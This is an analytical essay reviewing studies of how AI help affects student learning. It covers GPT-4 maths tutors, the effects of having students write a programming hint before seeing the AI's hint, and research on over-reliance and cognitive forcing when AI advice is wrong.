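The best-known evidence against unrestricted help comes from school mathematics. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani et al., 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) compared nearly a thousand high-school students who practised with one of two GPT-4 tools or without AI. "GPT Base" worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while "GPT Tutor" was instructed not to give away solutions and offered teacher-designed hints.

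| Compared with students without AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Grades in practice, with AI | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Grades in the exam, without AI | 17% lower | Harm largely avoided |

The percentages are relative, so 17% lower does not mean 17 points lower. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice and then struggled without it.

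According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, the students did not notice that ChatGPT had made them learn less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam when they hadn't. A teacher who relied on students' opinions would therefore have kept both tools.

GPT Tutor is an important alternative to deferral because its safeguards avoided most of the harm even though students could ask for help before trying a problem. But the tool both refused to give answers and offered hints from teachers, so the trial can't show which of the two mattered. Students also did much better in practice with GPT Tutor, but not on the exam.

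Codex, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models by the standards of late 2026. Current models make fewer mistakes in school mathematics and introductory programming, so students can copy from them more successfully. They may also explain things better. It isn't clear which change would matter more for learning, and the exact effect sizes in these trials are probably a poor guide to the effects of today's chatbots.

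Contractor and Reyes found that unrestricted help can also improve learning. They gave 210 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to study a new topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Some could use ChatGPT, and the others could use only the web and the college library. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, students with access to ChatGPT scored 0.25 standard deviations higher. A week later, they were still 0.27 standard deviations ahead.

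Cheating could explain part of the first result. About 1% of the students without AI later admitted using unauthorised help on the first test, and access to AI raised that share by almost ten percentage points. But no student reported cheating on the second test, where the advantage was just as large.

The results probably differ from those of the mathematics trial because the AI replaced different work. A student who gets the answer to an algebra problem loses practice at what the exam will test. At Middlebury, the AI mostly took over some of the drafting, and students spent more of their time reading and looking for information, which was useful for a test of facts and concepts. A programming exercise can resemble either case, depending on whether the student asks what a pandas function does and still writes the code, or asks for the finished program and loses the practice.

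### What students do when nobody makes them try first

Studies of programming students distinguish "LLM-first" students, who go straight to a large language model such as ChatGPT, from "self-first" students, who try the task alone before asking. *Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education* (Shao, Feijóo-García and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from earlier research and then looks at what students did over a whole exercise, in an introductory Python course with 163 students.

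The students had one 50-minute lecture period to finish a number-guessing game from a partly written program. They could use any chatbot, or none, and had to hand in their chat history with their code. Shao and colleagues identified eight patterns of chatbot use in 146 valid submissions and 662 prompts, ranging from handing over the whole task to improving the code step by step. The instructor had designed the exercise so that a chatbot's answer would be hard to submit unchanged, but more than 80% of the students still directly reused code from the AI.

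Students who handed everything over to the AI often got results as good as those of students who used it more selectively, so students have little reason to choose the slower way.

However, chat histories don't reliably show who tried the task first. A student may spend ten minutes on the program before opening a chatbot, and the transcript doesn't record that work. The short time limit also probably led more students to copy. In a 33-student trial in Munich, reported by the Technical University of Munich, students in all groups put efficiency ahead of learning when they were short of time.

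Students can be more restrained in using AI when they expect a test. In Contractor and Reyes's study at Middlebury, each correct answer earned a ticket in a cash lottery, and 31% of the students allowed to use AI didn't use it. In the whole group, 44% used it to explain difficult concepts and only 16% to draft responses. The topic and setting also differed from those of the Python class, so the incentives may not fully explain the difference.

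In a later version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes compare students by how they used ChatGPT. Those who had it do the work wrote essays that scored more than one standard deviation above those of the group without AI. On an unaided test a week later, they scored 0.24 standard deviations below that group, while students who had used ChatGPT for explanations and feedback scored 0.24 above it. The test results are weak evidence that the type of use matters, because only about seven students had ChatGPT do the work and neither difference was significant at the 5% level.

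A much larger sample of this kind still couldn't show what would happen if a course required everyone to try first. Self-first students may do better because they already know more, have more time, or enjoy programming, and requiring LLM-first students to submit an attempt wouldn't give them those advantages. But the rule might also help LLM-first students most, because self-first students would have tried anyway. Only a trial that randomly assigns the rule can distinguish between these possibilities.

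### Most trials don't vary when help appears

Weidlich, Gasevic and colleagues warn in *ChatGPT in Education* that researchers comparing AI with no AI can also mistake the effect of a teaching method for the effect of the technology. For example, the Warsaw platform gave one group an extra explanation after each failed submission. A human tutor's explanation might have had the same effect, in which case the benefit came from the extra feedback rather than from AI.

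Like Bastani and colleagues, Bassner and colleagues also varied how much the AI would reveal. This is closer to a choice course designers have to make, but in both trials students with either tool could ask for help from the start. As *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, researchers have randomly assigned interfaces and types of feedback, but not how learners use them. If GPT Tutor users learned more than GPT Base users, they may have tried harder before asking, or they may have asked just as early and got a more useful reply.

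The few trials that vary when or how learners get access are mostly from outside programming, such as one with chess learners and the economics experiment in which some students waited ten minutes for an AI tutor. To fill this gap, researchers could repeat the Munich trial with a fourth group that gets ChatGPT only after submitting a first version of the program. If that group learned more than the students who had ChatGPT throughout, the harm would come from getting help too early. If both groups learned the same amount, a course would do better to restrict what the AI reveals, or let students use it freely, than to delay access.

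## Does writing first help data-science students find errors and write better hints?

In a trial, Singh and colleagues randomly assigned students to write a hint before seeing the AI's, to open the AI's hint whenever they liked, or to work without AI. The students who wrote first produced clearly better hints than those without AI, and far fewer of their hints missed every mistake. They also scored slightly higher than the students with on-demand help, but that difference could be due to chance.

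The results came out in April 2026, but the trial took place in September 2023 and used GPT-4, which is now three years old. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-0613, a version from the summer of 2023. A course could get better AI hints today, which might change the results for both groups that received AI hints.

### An earlier trial that began with the AI's hint

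The idea of making students write first came out of an experiment in which some students saw the AI's hint first. Singh, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Learnersourcing and AI*, compared writing a hint alone with revising one from GPT-4. The 72 participants were master's students in an online data-visualisation course at the University of Michigan. Each was meant to do one exercise each way, but only 51 completed both.

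In each exercise, all the students worked on the same faulty program. Each program had one major mistake, such as plotting a statistical distribution with the wrong mean and standard deviation, and one or two minor ones, such as unlabelled axes. The researchers rated each hint from 1 to 7, and a hint had to cover every mistake to get a 6 or a 7.

| Average rating | First exercise | Second exercise |
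|---|---|---|
| Students who wrote alone | 4.90 | 3.72 |
| Students who revised the AI's hint | 5.41 | 4.00 |
| The AI's hint itself | 6 | 4 |

Revising the AI's hint led to a higher average rating in both exercises, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of these students wrote hints rated close to the one they started from. In the second exercise, GPT-4 did not find all the mistakes, and only 25% of the students who saw its hint found them all, compared with 19% of those who wrote alone.

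Some students noticed the problem themselves. One complained that GPT-4 "pigeonholes me into a thought process" based on its hint, and another wanted to investigate the code alone before seeing the AI's view. Singh and colleagues suggested showing the AI's hint as a "second opinion" after students had written their own. They tested this order in the later trial, but no group in that trial saw the AI's hint first, so it can't show whether writing first works better.

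### Who took part and what they did

The later trial ran in a four-week online data-science course for graduate students, also at Michigan. The students' average age was 31. Of the 101 who enrolled, 97 did the first hint-writing task and 95 did the second, a week later. Dropout is therefore unlikely to explain the differences in hint quality, although many more students missed the test at the end of the course.

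Both tasks followed a programming assignment the students had just finished, and both started with a worked example of how to write a hint. In the first task, 30 students worked without AI, 39 had on-demand assistance and 28 had deferred assistance.

Students earned points for completing the task, whatever the quality of their hints, and they didn't get feedback on the hints. They therefore had little reason to spend long on a difficult program unless they found the exercise useful or interesting.

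### How the course chose a faulty program for each student

Writing a hint is easier if the correct and incorrect programs take a similar approach. If one student filters a table row by row and another groups it first, most of the differences between their programs have nothing to do with any mistake. Singh and colleagues therefore automated the choice of program:

1. The system retrieved the student's own final submission if it was correct. If it wasn't, the system used the instructor's solution.
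2. It extracted the names of the libraries and functions in that program, and did the same for incorrect programs that an earlier class had submitted. This step used a standard Python module that breaks code into its grammatical parts.
3. It picked the incorrect program whose names overlapped most with those in the correct one.

The Jaccard coefficient measured the overlap. It is the number of names that appear in both programs, divided by the number of distinct names in the two combined. It runs from 0, when the programs share no names, to 1, when they contain exactly the same names.

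Suppose a student's correct program uses `pandas`, `read_csv` and `len`, and the system has two incorrect programs to choose from:

| Incorrect program | Names it uses | Names in common | Different names in total | Jaccard coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `pandas`, `read_csv`, `len`, `round` | 3 | 4 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| B | `pandas`, `read_csv`, `groupby`, `size` | 2 | 5 | 2/5 = 0.40 |

The system would choose program A. The extra name in that program happens to indicate a mistake, since the assignment told students not to round.

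The coefficient doesn't measure how a program uses its functions. Two programs that both use `len` to count children will match perfectly even if one counts the wrong children. That suits this exercise, because the student gets a program that looks familiar and has to find the difference in its logic.

But the method doesn't control how hard the mistakes are to find. One student might get a program with a single wrong column name, while another gets one with a wrong denominator and unwanted rounding. The system used 12 incorrect programs for the first task and 13 for the second, so each program went to about eight students on average.

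### How Singh and colleagues scored a hint

Each hint got one score for content and one for communication. The content score depended on how many of the mistakes the hint identified and whether it included anything the reader didn't need in order to fix them. Unneeded material could be harmless, such as advice on formatting the code, or harmful, if it would teach the reader something wrong. The communication score depended on whether the hint was specific without giving away the solution, had a constructive tone, and avoided repetition.

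The total could range from 1, for a hint that someone could use unchanged, to −6, for a hint that identified none of the mistakes. Each step down in quality usually lowered the score by one point, but the step to harmful material lowered it by two, because Singh and colleagues thought misleading a student was worse than being vague or blunt.

Consider this made-up hint for the chickenpox function, which divides by all the vaccinated children and rounds the result:

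> Wrong denominator, and don't round. This is careless. Also, select the vaccinated children with >= 0 instead of > 0.

The hint identifies both mistakes, but its last sentence is harmful because a filter of `>= 0` would also keep children who had no doses of the vaccine. A hint that covers every mistake but includes harmful material scores −2 for content. This one is also harsh and doesn't explain what is wrong with the denominator. Because it is neither well phrased nor specific, it scores another −2 for communication, for a total of −4.

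Hints in the trial received seven different scores (−6, −4, −3, −2, −1, 0 and 1), which Singh and colleagues converted into ratings from 1 to 7. The made-up hint would get a 2, and "Check your code" would get a 1. A student who finds both mistakes can therefore be rated just one point above a student who finds neither, so the overall rating is not a good measure of error identification. The content score measures it more closely, though it also includes the penalty for unneeded material.

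The conversion also makes finding nothing look slightly less bad. On the original scale, finding nothing scored −6, two points below the next score in use, but it converts to a rating of 1, only one point below a 2. This matters for the main result because the groups differed so much in how often they found nothing.

### GPT-4 wrote mediocre hints

Singh and colleagues generated the AI's hints with a zero-shot prompt, which gives instructions but no examples of a good answer. Singh, Brooks and Wang reproduce the wording in their slides for an earlier presentation of the trial, *The Impact of Student-AI Collaborative Feedback Generation on Learning Outcomes*. They asked GPT-4 for a specific hint of fewer than 100 words that would suit a novice and help them fix the code without revealing the full solution. The prompt included the assignment, a correct program and the incorrect one, so GPT-4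 had the same material as the students.

There were 25 AI hints, one for each incorrect program. The researchers rated them with the same rubric as the students' hints:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task (12 hints) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Second task (13 hints) | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Both tasks (25 hints) | 2 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 0 |

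The ratings total 97, an average of about 3.9 out of 7. None of the hints was perfect, and two failed to identify any mistake. The hints were also far longer on average than the students' hints, and several were repetitive.

GPT-4 could do better with a more careful procedure. Phung, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Gaps Between Student and Expert Evaluations of AI-Generated Programming Hints*, used such a procedure in an introductory data-science programming course at the same university. Their system first ran the student's program to get its output, then asked GPT-4 to correct the program, explain the bugs, and finally write a hint about one of them. Two experts judged 105 of 139 hints (76%) to be high-quality.

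Newer and cheaper models can also write useful hints. *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (Heickal and Lan, 2026) describes a Python course in autumn 2025 that used gpt-4o-mini to save money. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, labelled 409 of 442 hints (92.5%) as helpful. One language model may overrate another's hints, so this figure is weaker evidence than the experts' ratings.

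Both systems' hints also had to address only one problem in the student's code, while Singh and colleagues gave full marks only to hints that covered every mistake. Phung and colleagues could rate a clear hint about the denominator in the chickenpox function as high-quality even if it didn't mention the rounding.

Better AI hints would probably raise students' ratings in both the deferred and on-demand groups, but they would also make those ratings less informative about the students. The AI's hints in 2023 were mediocre, so students had something to add. If the AI's hint always covered every mistake, a student could get a high rating by rewording it, whether or not they had written a draft first.

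### Deferred students did better than students without AI

Singh and colleagues compared the final hints using a statistical model that accounted for the week, whether the program had one mistake or several, and the fact that most students wrote two hints. The p-values in the table include Tukey's adjustment, which makes it harder for a result to count as significant when researchers compare several pairs of groups.

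| | No assistance | On-demand | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in first and second task | 30 and 28 | 39 and 38 | 28 and 29 |
| Rating compared with no assistance | | +0.75 (p = 0.08) | +1.10 (p = 0.01) |
| Final hints that found no mistake | about 45% | about 25% | about 12.5% |

An advantage of 1.1 points on a seven-point scale is substantial but imprecise. The standard error is 0.37, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.4 to 1.8. On the original scale, which penalized finding nothing more heavily, the gap would be about 1.4 points. On-demand assistance also seemed to help, but its effect was not significant at the usual 5% level after the adjustment.

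The share of hints that missed every mistake is easier to interpret. About 26 of the 58 hints from students without AI missed every mistake, compared with 19 of 77 from the on-demand group and seven of 57 from the deferred group. Deferred students also scored significantly higher than students without AI on identifying mistakes and leaving out unneeded material (p = 0.03).

Students in the group without AI identified no mistakes in almost half their hints, even though they had a correct program to compare with the faulty one. Some of the mistakes involved difficult logic, but some students also missed trivial ones or wrote only vague advice. Singh and colleagues suspect that these students did the minimum needed to get the points.

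A student in the deferred group who cared just as little would still have seen the AI's hint before submitting, and could have taken a mistake from it with almost no effort. The comparison with no assistance therefore mixes the benefit of writing first with the benefit of having an AI hint. It shows that the deferred exercise produces better hints than working alone, but does not separate out the effect of writing first.

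### What students changed after seeing the AI's hint

Nearly all the deferred students changed their hint after seeing the AI's. One student kept the original in the first week, and four did in the second.

After seeing the AI's hint, about 52% of the students improved their own. Many of them pointed out mistakes they had missed before, and others removed misleading material, improved the tone or made their advice more specific. About 32% wrote a second version of much the same quality as the first. The AI's hint also led about 39% of students to make a change for the worse, sometimes alongside an improvement.

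One improved hint was for a version of the chickenpox problem. In the first draft, the student explained what belonged in the denominator and added, "This code also includes cases where chicken pox was caught." The revision began with advice to "Focus on correctly filtering vaccinated children" by whether they had caught the disease, and then to "Ensure that your denominator includes only cases" of vaccinated people who had not caught it.

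Singh and colleagues present this as a gain in clarity. The second version does give the reader something to do, while the first mostly points out a fault. But the student already understood the problem with the denominator before seeing the AI's hint, so in this case the AI helped them explain the mistake more than find it.

The revisions that added missed mistakes matter more for error identification. Deferral may have worked as intended, with students looking for mistakes themselves, learning from the AI's hint that they had overlooked one, and going back to the code. But students may also have copied the missing mistake from the hint without checking it. Students in both AI groups struggled to find mistakes that GPT-4 had missed, so at least some of them were probably relying on it.

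### The gap between deferred and on-demand help is uncertain

Singh and colleagues write in their abstract that deferring AI assistance "leads to the highest-quality hints", and the deferred group did have the best average. But the trial doesn't clearly show whether students in a course that already allows AI would write better hints if they had to write first.

The deferred and on-demand groups did not differ significantly in either overall ratings or content scores. Only the deferred group had a statistically significant advantage over no assistance, but that doesn't show that deferral works better than on-demand assistance. The deferred and on-demand groups' advantages were 1.10 and 0.75 points respectively, a difference of only 0.35.

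The published standard errors and group sizes allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty. If ratings varied about equally in all three groups, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.35-point difference runs from about −0.3 to 1.0. Compared with on-demand help, deferral could therefore raise ratings by as much as a full point or lower them slightly. A two-group trial would need around 260 students per group to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 0.35 points.

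The best evidence for deferral is that 12.5% of the deferred group's hints missed every mistake, half the share in the on-demand group. The counts are small, at about seven hints in the deferred group and 19 in the on-demand group, and Singh and colleagues don't report a separate test of the difference.

Some of the gap between the two designs may also have come from who saw the AI's hint, since around 20% of the on-demand group never opened it. Suppose those students missed every mistake in 45% of their hints, the same rate as the group without AI. They would then account for nine of the 25 percentage points of on-demand hints that missed every mistake. The other 16 points would come from the 80% who opened the AI's hint, so about 20% of their hints missed every mistake. Counting only those students, the gap would shrink from 12.5 points to 7.5.

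That calculation could easily be wrong, because students who didn't open the hint may have differed from the others. Some may have been confident programmers who had already found the mistakes, in which case not opening the hint wouldn't explain the gap. Others may have wanted to finish quickly. Another 17% of the on-demand group opened the hint but seemed to disregard it, leaving out mistakes it had correctly explained. Some of those students wrote poor hints and some wrote very good ones.

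Only deferred students were told to compare the two hints, which may also have mattered. A course could tell on-demand students to open the AI's hint and check their draft against it before submitting. If their hints were then as good as the deferred students' hints, there would be less reason to make students wait for the AI.

### The second draft might have helped without any AI

The trial also had no group that wrote a hint and then revised it without seeing an AI hint. Some of the deferred group's advantage over students without AI could therefore have come from revising, or from spending longer on the task, especially in the first week.

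*Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom* shows why this control matters. In that trial, 459 upper-secondary students of English as a foreign language wrote an argumentative essay, and all of them then revised it. Students who revised with feedback from GPT-3.5 improved more than those who revised without it, by a small 0.19 standard deviations. If the control group had written only one draft, the measured effect of the AI feedback would also have included any improvement from revising alone.

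The result may not carry over to debugging. A student can often tell that a paragraph is clumsy by rereading it, but a student who has overlooked a wrong denominator once may overlook it again. I expect a second look to improve a hint's wording more than it increases the number of mistakes the hint covers. Either way, this control would only separate the effect of the AI's hint from the effect of revising, and wouldn't show whether students have to write before they see the hint.

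Singh and colleagues already have the data to compare the deferred students' first drafts with the baseline group's hints, both written without AI. If the two sets are about equally good, the deferred group's advantage must have come from what happened after the first draft. If the first drafts are better, the deferred students may have tried harder because they expected a comparison with the AI, or they may have been stronger students.

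### The ratings depended on one person and 25 programs

Two people tested the rubric until they agreed reasonably well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. The first author then rated all the hints. Singh and colleagues don't say that this author was unaware of which group had written each hint. A rater who hopes that deferral works may unknowingly score borderline hints from the deferred group a little more generously.

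Medical researchers have studied this kind of bias in more detail. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) reviewed 47 studies in *The impact of blinding on trial results* and concluded that trials probably overstate a treatment's benefits when the people assessing the results know who received it. The effect was modest. In the most relevant of those studies, which looked at subjective ratings on a continuous scale, unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by about 0.2 standard deviations.

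In the earlier hint-writing trial, the standard deviation of the ratings was between 1.4 and 1.9 points. An exaggeration of 0.2 standard deviations would be about 0.3 points on a similar scale, which is far too little to explain the 1.1-point advantage over students without AI but almost as large as the difference between deferred and on-demand help. Hint-writing may differ from medicine, and there is no evidence that the ratings were biased towards either group. A second rater who didn't know the groups could easily check this, although some hints would be recognisable because they echo the AI's wording.

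The choice of programs also makes the results less certain. Students in the same week shared only 12 or 13 incorrect programs, and the quality of the AI hints for these programs ranged from 1 to 6. If more deferred students happened to get programs with good AI hints, their ratings would have risen regardless of deferral. The statistical model accounted for the number of mistakes in a program, but not for the program itself or the quality of its AI hint. Singh and colleagues say they had too few students to examine the effect of hint quality.

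A high rating also doesn't guarantee that a hint would help anyone. Nobody in the trial used the students' hints to repair a program. When Phung and colleagues asked the students who had received AI hints for their opinion, the students found 37 of the 105 expert-approved hints unhelpful. Often the student wanted more detail or was worried about a different problem from the one the hint addressed. Giving hints from all three groups to students with the same faulty code would show whether the deferred group's advantage is large enough to benefit those students.

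## Does a first attempt reduce over-reliance on the AI's answer?

People who answer before seeing an AI's suggestion are less likely to accept a wrong one, at least when they are choosing from a list. In the hint-writing trial, however, most students in both AI groups missed mistakes that the AI's hint had left out, and flaws from that hint appeared more often in the work of students who had written a draft first.

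### Why having an answer of your own might help

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make doctors stop and think before they settle on a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues applied it to AI because they doubted that people evaluate every AI suggestion. Evaluation takes effort, so people may instead follow or ignore the AI based on a general impression of how good it is. Adding an explanation doesn't necessarily help, because people can treat its mere presence as a sign that the AI is competent.

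A student who has already attempted the task can compare the AI's suggestion with their own answer. Suppose a student has decided that the chickenpox function divides by the wrong group of children, but the AI suggests that the error is in the filter for vaccinated children. The disagreement gives the student a reason to recheck the code. A student who reads the AI's hint first may spend all their time on the filter and never think about the denominator.

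Committing to a wrong answer could also make a student dismiss a correct hint, because people tend to stick to their first idea. A good test of cognitive forcing therefore has to include both right and wrong advice.

### People followed fewer wrong suggestions

The meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues had 199 participants from Mechanical Turk, who answered 12 scored questions with each design they used. On three of the 12, the simulated AI failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, though it was visible in the photograph, and suggested replacing a different one.

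| When the AI was wrong | Chose the right ingredient | Chose the AI's wrong ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing clearly reduced over-reliance, but people in the cognitive forcing conditions still found the right ingredient only about half as often as people who never saw the AI's suggestion.

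The figures for cognitive forcing combine three designs, in which people answered first, waited 30 seconds, or pressed a button to see the AI's suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the designs, so the experiment doesn't show that requiring a first attempt works better than offering help on demand. But only about 50 people used each design, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

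Forcing barely changed accuracy across all the questions. People chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing, compared with 56% when they saw the suggestion immediately. Since forcing improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, it must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. A rough calculation from the published averages gives 67% accuracy on those questions with forcing and 72% without. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also criticizes the forcing designs for reducing reliance on correct suggestions.

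Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted these designs slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that forcing mainly benefited people who enjoy demanding mental work. In that group, the share who followed the AI to the wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57%. Among everyone else it fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that was not statistically significant. But the share who chose the right ingredient rose by similar amounts in both groups, 21 and 17 percentage points, so the evidence that forcing widens the gap between them is fairly weak.

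A newer experiment is closer to education and separates right from wrong advice more carefully. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave classroom scenarios to 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. For each one, the trainees chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice was to call on students at random, on the grounds that the student's silence showed a lack of engagement.

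One group answered before seeing the AI's advice and could then change their answers. A second group saw the advice first, and a third worked without AI. Half of the 12 pieces of advice were wrong.

| | Own answer first | AI's advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading advice: plan and reason both right | 54% | 37% |
| Misleading advice: plan and reason both copied from the AI | 26% | 47% |
| Correct advice: plan and reason both right | 65% | 66% |

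When the AI's advice was misleading, trainees who answered first did about as well as those without AI, while those who saw the advice first did worse. There was little sign that answering first made people stubborn. Yan acknowledges that the results can't rule out a modest loss when the advice is correct.

This is good evidence against showing people the AI's advice before they give their own answer. It is weaker evidence about on-demand help, because trainees in the second group had no chance to think before the advice appeared.

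Cognitive forcing doesn't always work, either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with 373 participants in which three forms of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence.

Trainees and meal-planners also chose from a list of options that included the right answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most research on over-reliance has used multiple-choice decisions like these. A student writing a hint, however, has to find the mistakes in the code without knowing how many there are.

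### Students missed what the AI's hint left out

Singh and colleagues found that students in both AI groups struggled to identify mistakes that the AI's hint left out. Most of these were difficult errors of logic, but some were trivial, such as unwanted rounding to five decimal places. Most students in both groups missed the rounding error despite the warning that the hint might be incomplete.

Singh and colleagues see this as a possible sign of over-reliance. To show that, they would need evidence that students without AI noticed the rounding more often, but they don't report how many did. Students in that group missed every mistake in about 45% of their hints, so many may have overlooked the rounding too. If so, the AI's hint failed to help with the rounding but didn't cause students to miss it.

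In the clearest case of over-reliance, a deferred student's first draft included the fix for a mistake, but the student deleted it when revising. Singh and colleagues think this may have happened because the AI's hint didn't mention that mistake. They report only one such case, which suggests that students rarely dropped fixes for mistakes they had already found. More often, students probably hadn't found the mistake, and the AI's hint gave them no reason to keep looking.

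In the earlier trial by Singh and colleagues, 96% of the students who revised the AI's incomplete hint in the second exercise said that doing so helped them at least somewhat to think critically about GPT-4's responses, but only a quarter of them found every mistake. Students' own reports are therefore a poor guide to whether they checked the AI's work successfully.

A stronger warning might not help much. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) told some pupils in a Tokyo school that a cartoon fox in their mathematics software could make mistakes, and told the others only to read its messages carefully. Among the 252 pupils in the analysis, those who got the warning requested more hints from the fox, about 1.1 per step compared with 0.75, and made about as many errors as the others. This shows that warning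 pupils about a source of help can lead them to use it more. But the fox's advice was always correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warning helps pupils catch a mistake.

### Flaws from the AI's hint spread to students' work

Singh and colleagues found that the AI's hint harmed the work of about 39% of deferred students, compared with about 17% of the hints from the on-demand group. Students added unnecessary or repetitive material, or gave away the solution. In a first draft, one student asked whether the reader was using the right column and what that column represented. The student then revised the hint to explain what the column contained and name the one to use instead. The revision is clearer but leaves the reader much less to work out.

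Singh and colleagues think the difference arose because deferred students had to look at the AI's hint and revise their own, while on-demand students could ignore it. This probably explains part of the gap. If the 37% of on-demand students who never opened the AI's hint or seemed to disregard it picked up no flaws from it, the rate among the rest was about 27%, which is closer to the deferred students' 39% but still lower.

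Flaws may also have been easier to detect in the deferred group, because the first drafts showed what had got worse. If an on-demand student wrote a repetitive hint, there was no first draft to compare it with, and the student might have written it that way without the AI's influence.

Singh and colleagues also argue that the AI's hint mostly damaged the wording of deferred students' hints, not their coverage of mistakes. Their results broadly support this. The deferred group had the smallest share of hints that missed every mistake, and the highest average rating even after losing points for these flaws. But some of the damage went beyond wording. The rubric counts unnecessary material as a content problem, and the student who deleted a correct fix lost coverage. Giving away the solution is also a serious fault, even in a hint that covers the mistakes well.

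The earlier trial suggests that students can sometimes filter out such flaws. Both of its AI hints contained unnecessary information. In the first exercise, 16% of the students who revised the AI's hint included unnecessary information in their own hints, compared with 23% of those who wrote alone. In the second, the figures were 54% and 33%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the second AI hint was also the worse of the two. Singh and colleagues recommend screening AI hints for quality before students see them. Shorter and more accurate hints would give students fewer flaws to copy, whether they see the hint before or after writing.

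### Asking too early, copying, and stopping too soon

These results look contradictory partly because researchers use "over-reliance" for several different behaviours. A student may ask for help before thinking, copy what the AI wrote, or stop looking for mistakes after going through the ones the AI listed. Deferral should affect each behaviour differently.

Deferral directly prevents students from asking too early, unless they submit a token draft just to see the AI's hint.

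A first attempt should reduce copying because students can compare the AI's hint with their own. Yan's results support this when the AI's advice is wrong. However, the comparison is useful only if the student's draft is reasonably good. A confident but mistaken hint may still convince a student who has no idea what is wrong with the chickenpox function. In the hint-writing trial, deferral didn't stop students from copying the AI's poor wording, perhaps because the instruction to revise encouraged them to borrow from the AI's hint.

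There is much less reason to expect deferral to stop students from treating the AI's list as complete. Psychologists distinguish commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, from omission errors, in which people fail to act because an automated system gave no prompt (*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*). The studies by Buçinca and colleagues and by Yan tested for commission errors, but missing the rounding is an omission error.

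Omission errors are harder to prevent because checking for them takes more work. If the AI's hint is that the denominator is wrong, the student can check it by reading one line of code, but has to debug the whole function again to find out whether the hint left anything out. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Having a list of mistakes saves a student almost no effort in checking whether the list is complete.

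A first draft can still help with omissions. If the student noticed the rounding before seeing the AI's hint, it is already in the draft and will probably stay there. But deferral doesn't help the student notice it, unless the student looks harder when working alone.

A specific instruction at the second stage might reduce over-reliance more. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several ways of making 214 people think about an AI's plan for a piece of writing. The most effective, "Assumptions", focused on analysing the plan's argument. A comparable instruction in hint-writing would be to find one mistake in the code that the AI's hint doesn't mention. Singh and colleagues instead asked students to compare the two hints, which they could do without looking at the code again.

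### Students can fix AI mistakes when a test fails

Students handle AI mistakes much better when they are alerted to them. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students in an introductory C course at the University of Auckland. Students described a program in words, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the code. If the code passed all the tests, the system had the model add a small bug, such as a loop that runs one step too far, and showed that version to the student. The student could then edit the code or write another prompt.

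When the first bug students met was a deliberate one, 68% started by editing the code. Of those, 92% got the program working without another prompt. When the first bug came from the student's own prompt, only 45% started by editing, and 63% of them succeeded. Pădurean and colleagues caution that the deliberate bugs were easier to fix because the system added them only to code that already worked. The median repair changed four characters.

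These students knew from a failing test that the code was still wrong. Students in the hint-writing trial knew that their program was faulty, but not whether the AI's hint covered all its faults. For the chickenpox function, a test would have shown whether any faults remained. A student who corrected only the denominator would get 0.05263 instead of the expected 0.0526316, and would have to look again. Testing may expose an incomplete hint more reliably than asking students to write a hint first.

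The Auckland course had no comparison group, so it can't show whether practice with deliberate bugs makes students more careful with AI code later. It also didn't measure whether students would have noticed the bugs without the tests.

Balakrishnan, Kway and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Perfect Assistant*, describe a system that required more judgement from students. In one mode, the AI wrote deliberately flawed code, which students had to accept or reject. Across four lab sessions with 907 students in Singapore, pass rates ranged from 39% to 78% in this mode and from 77% to 92% in the ordinary chat mode. The two modes used problems of different difficulty, so the flawed code may not explain the gap. Balakrishnan and colleagues didn't measure learning, and they worry that repeated failure could discourage weaker students or reinforce their misconceptions.

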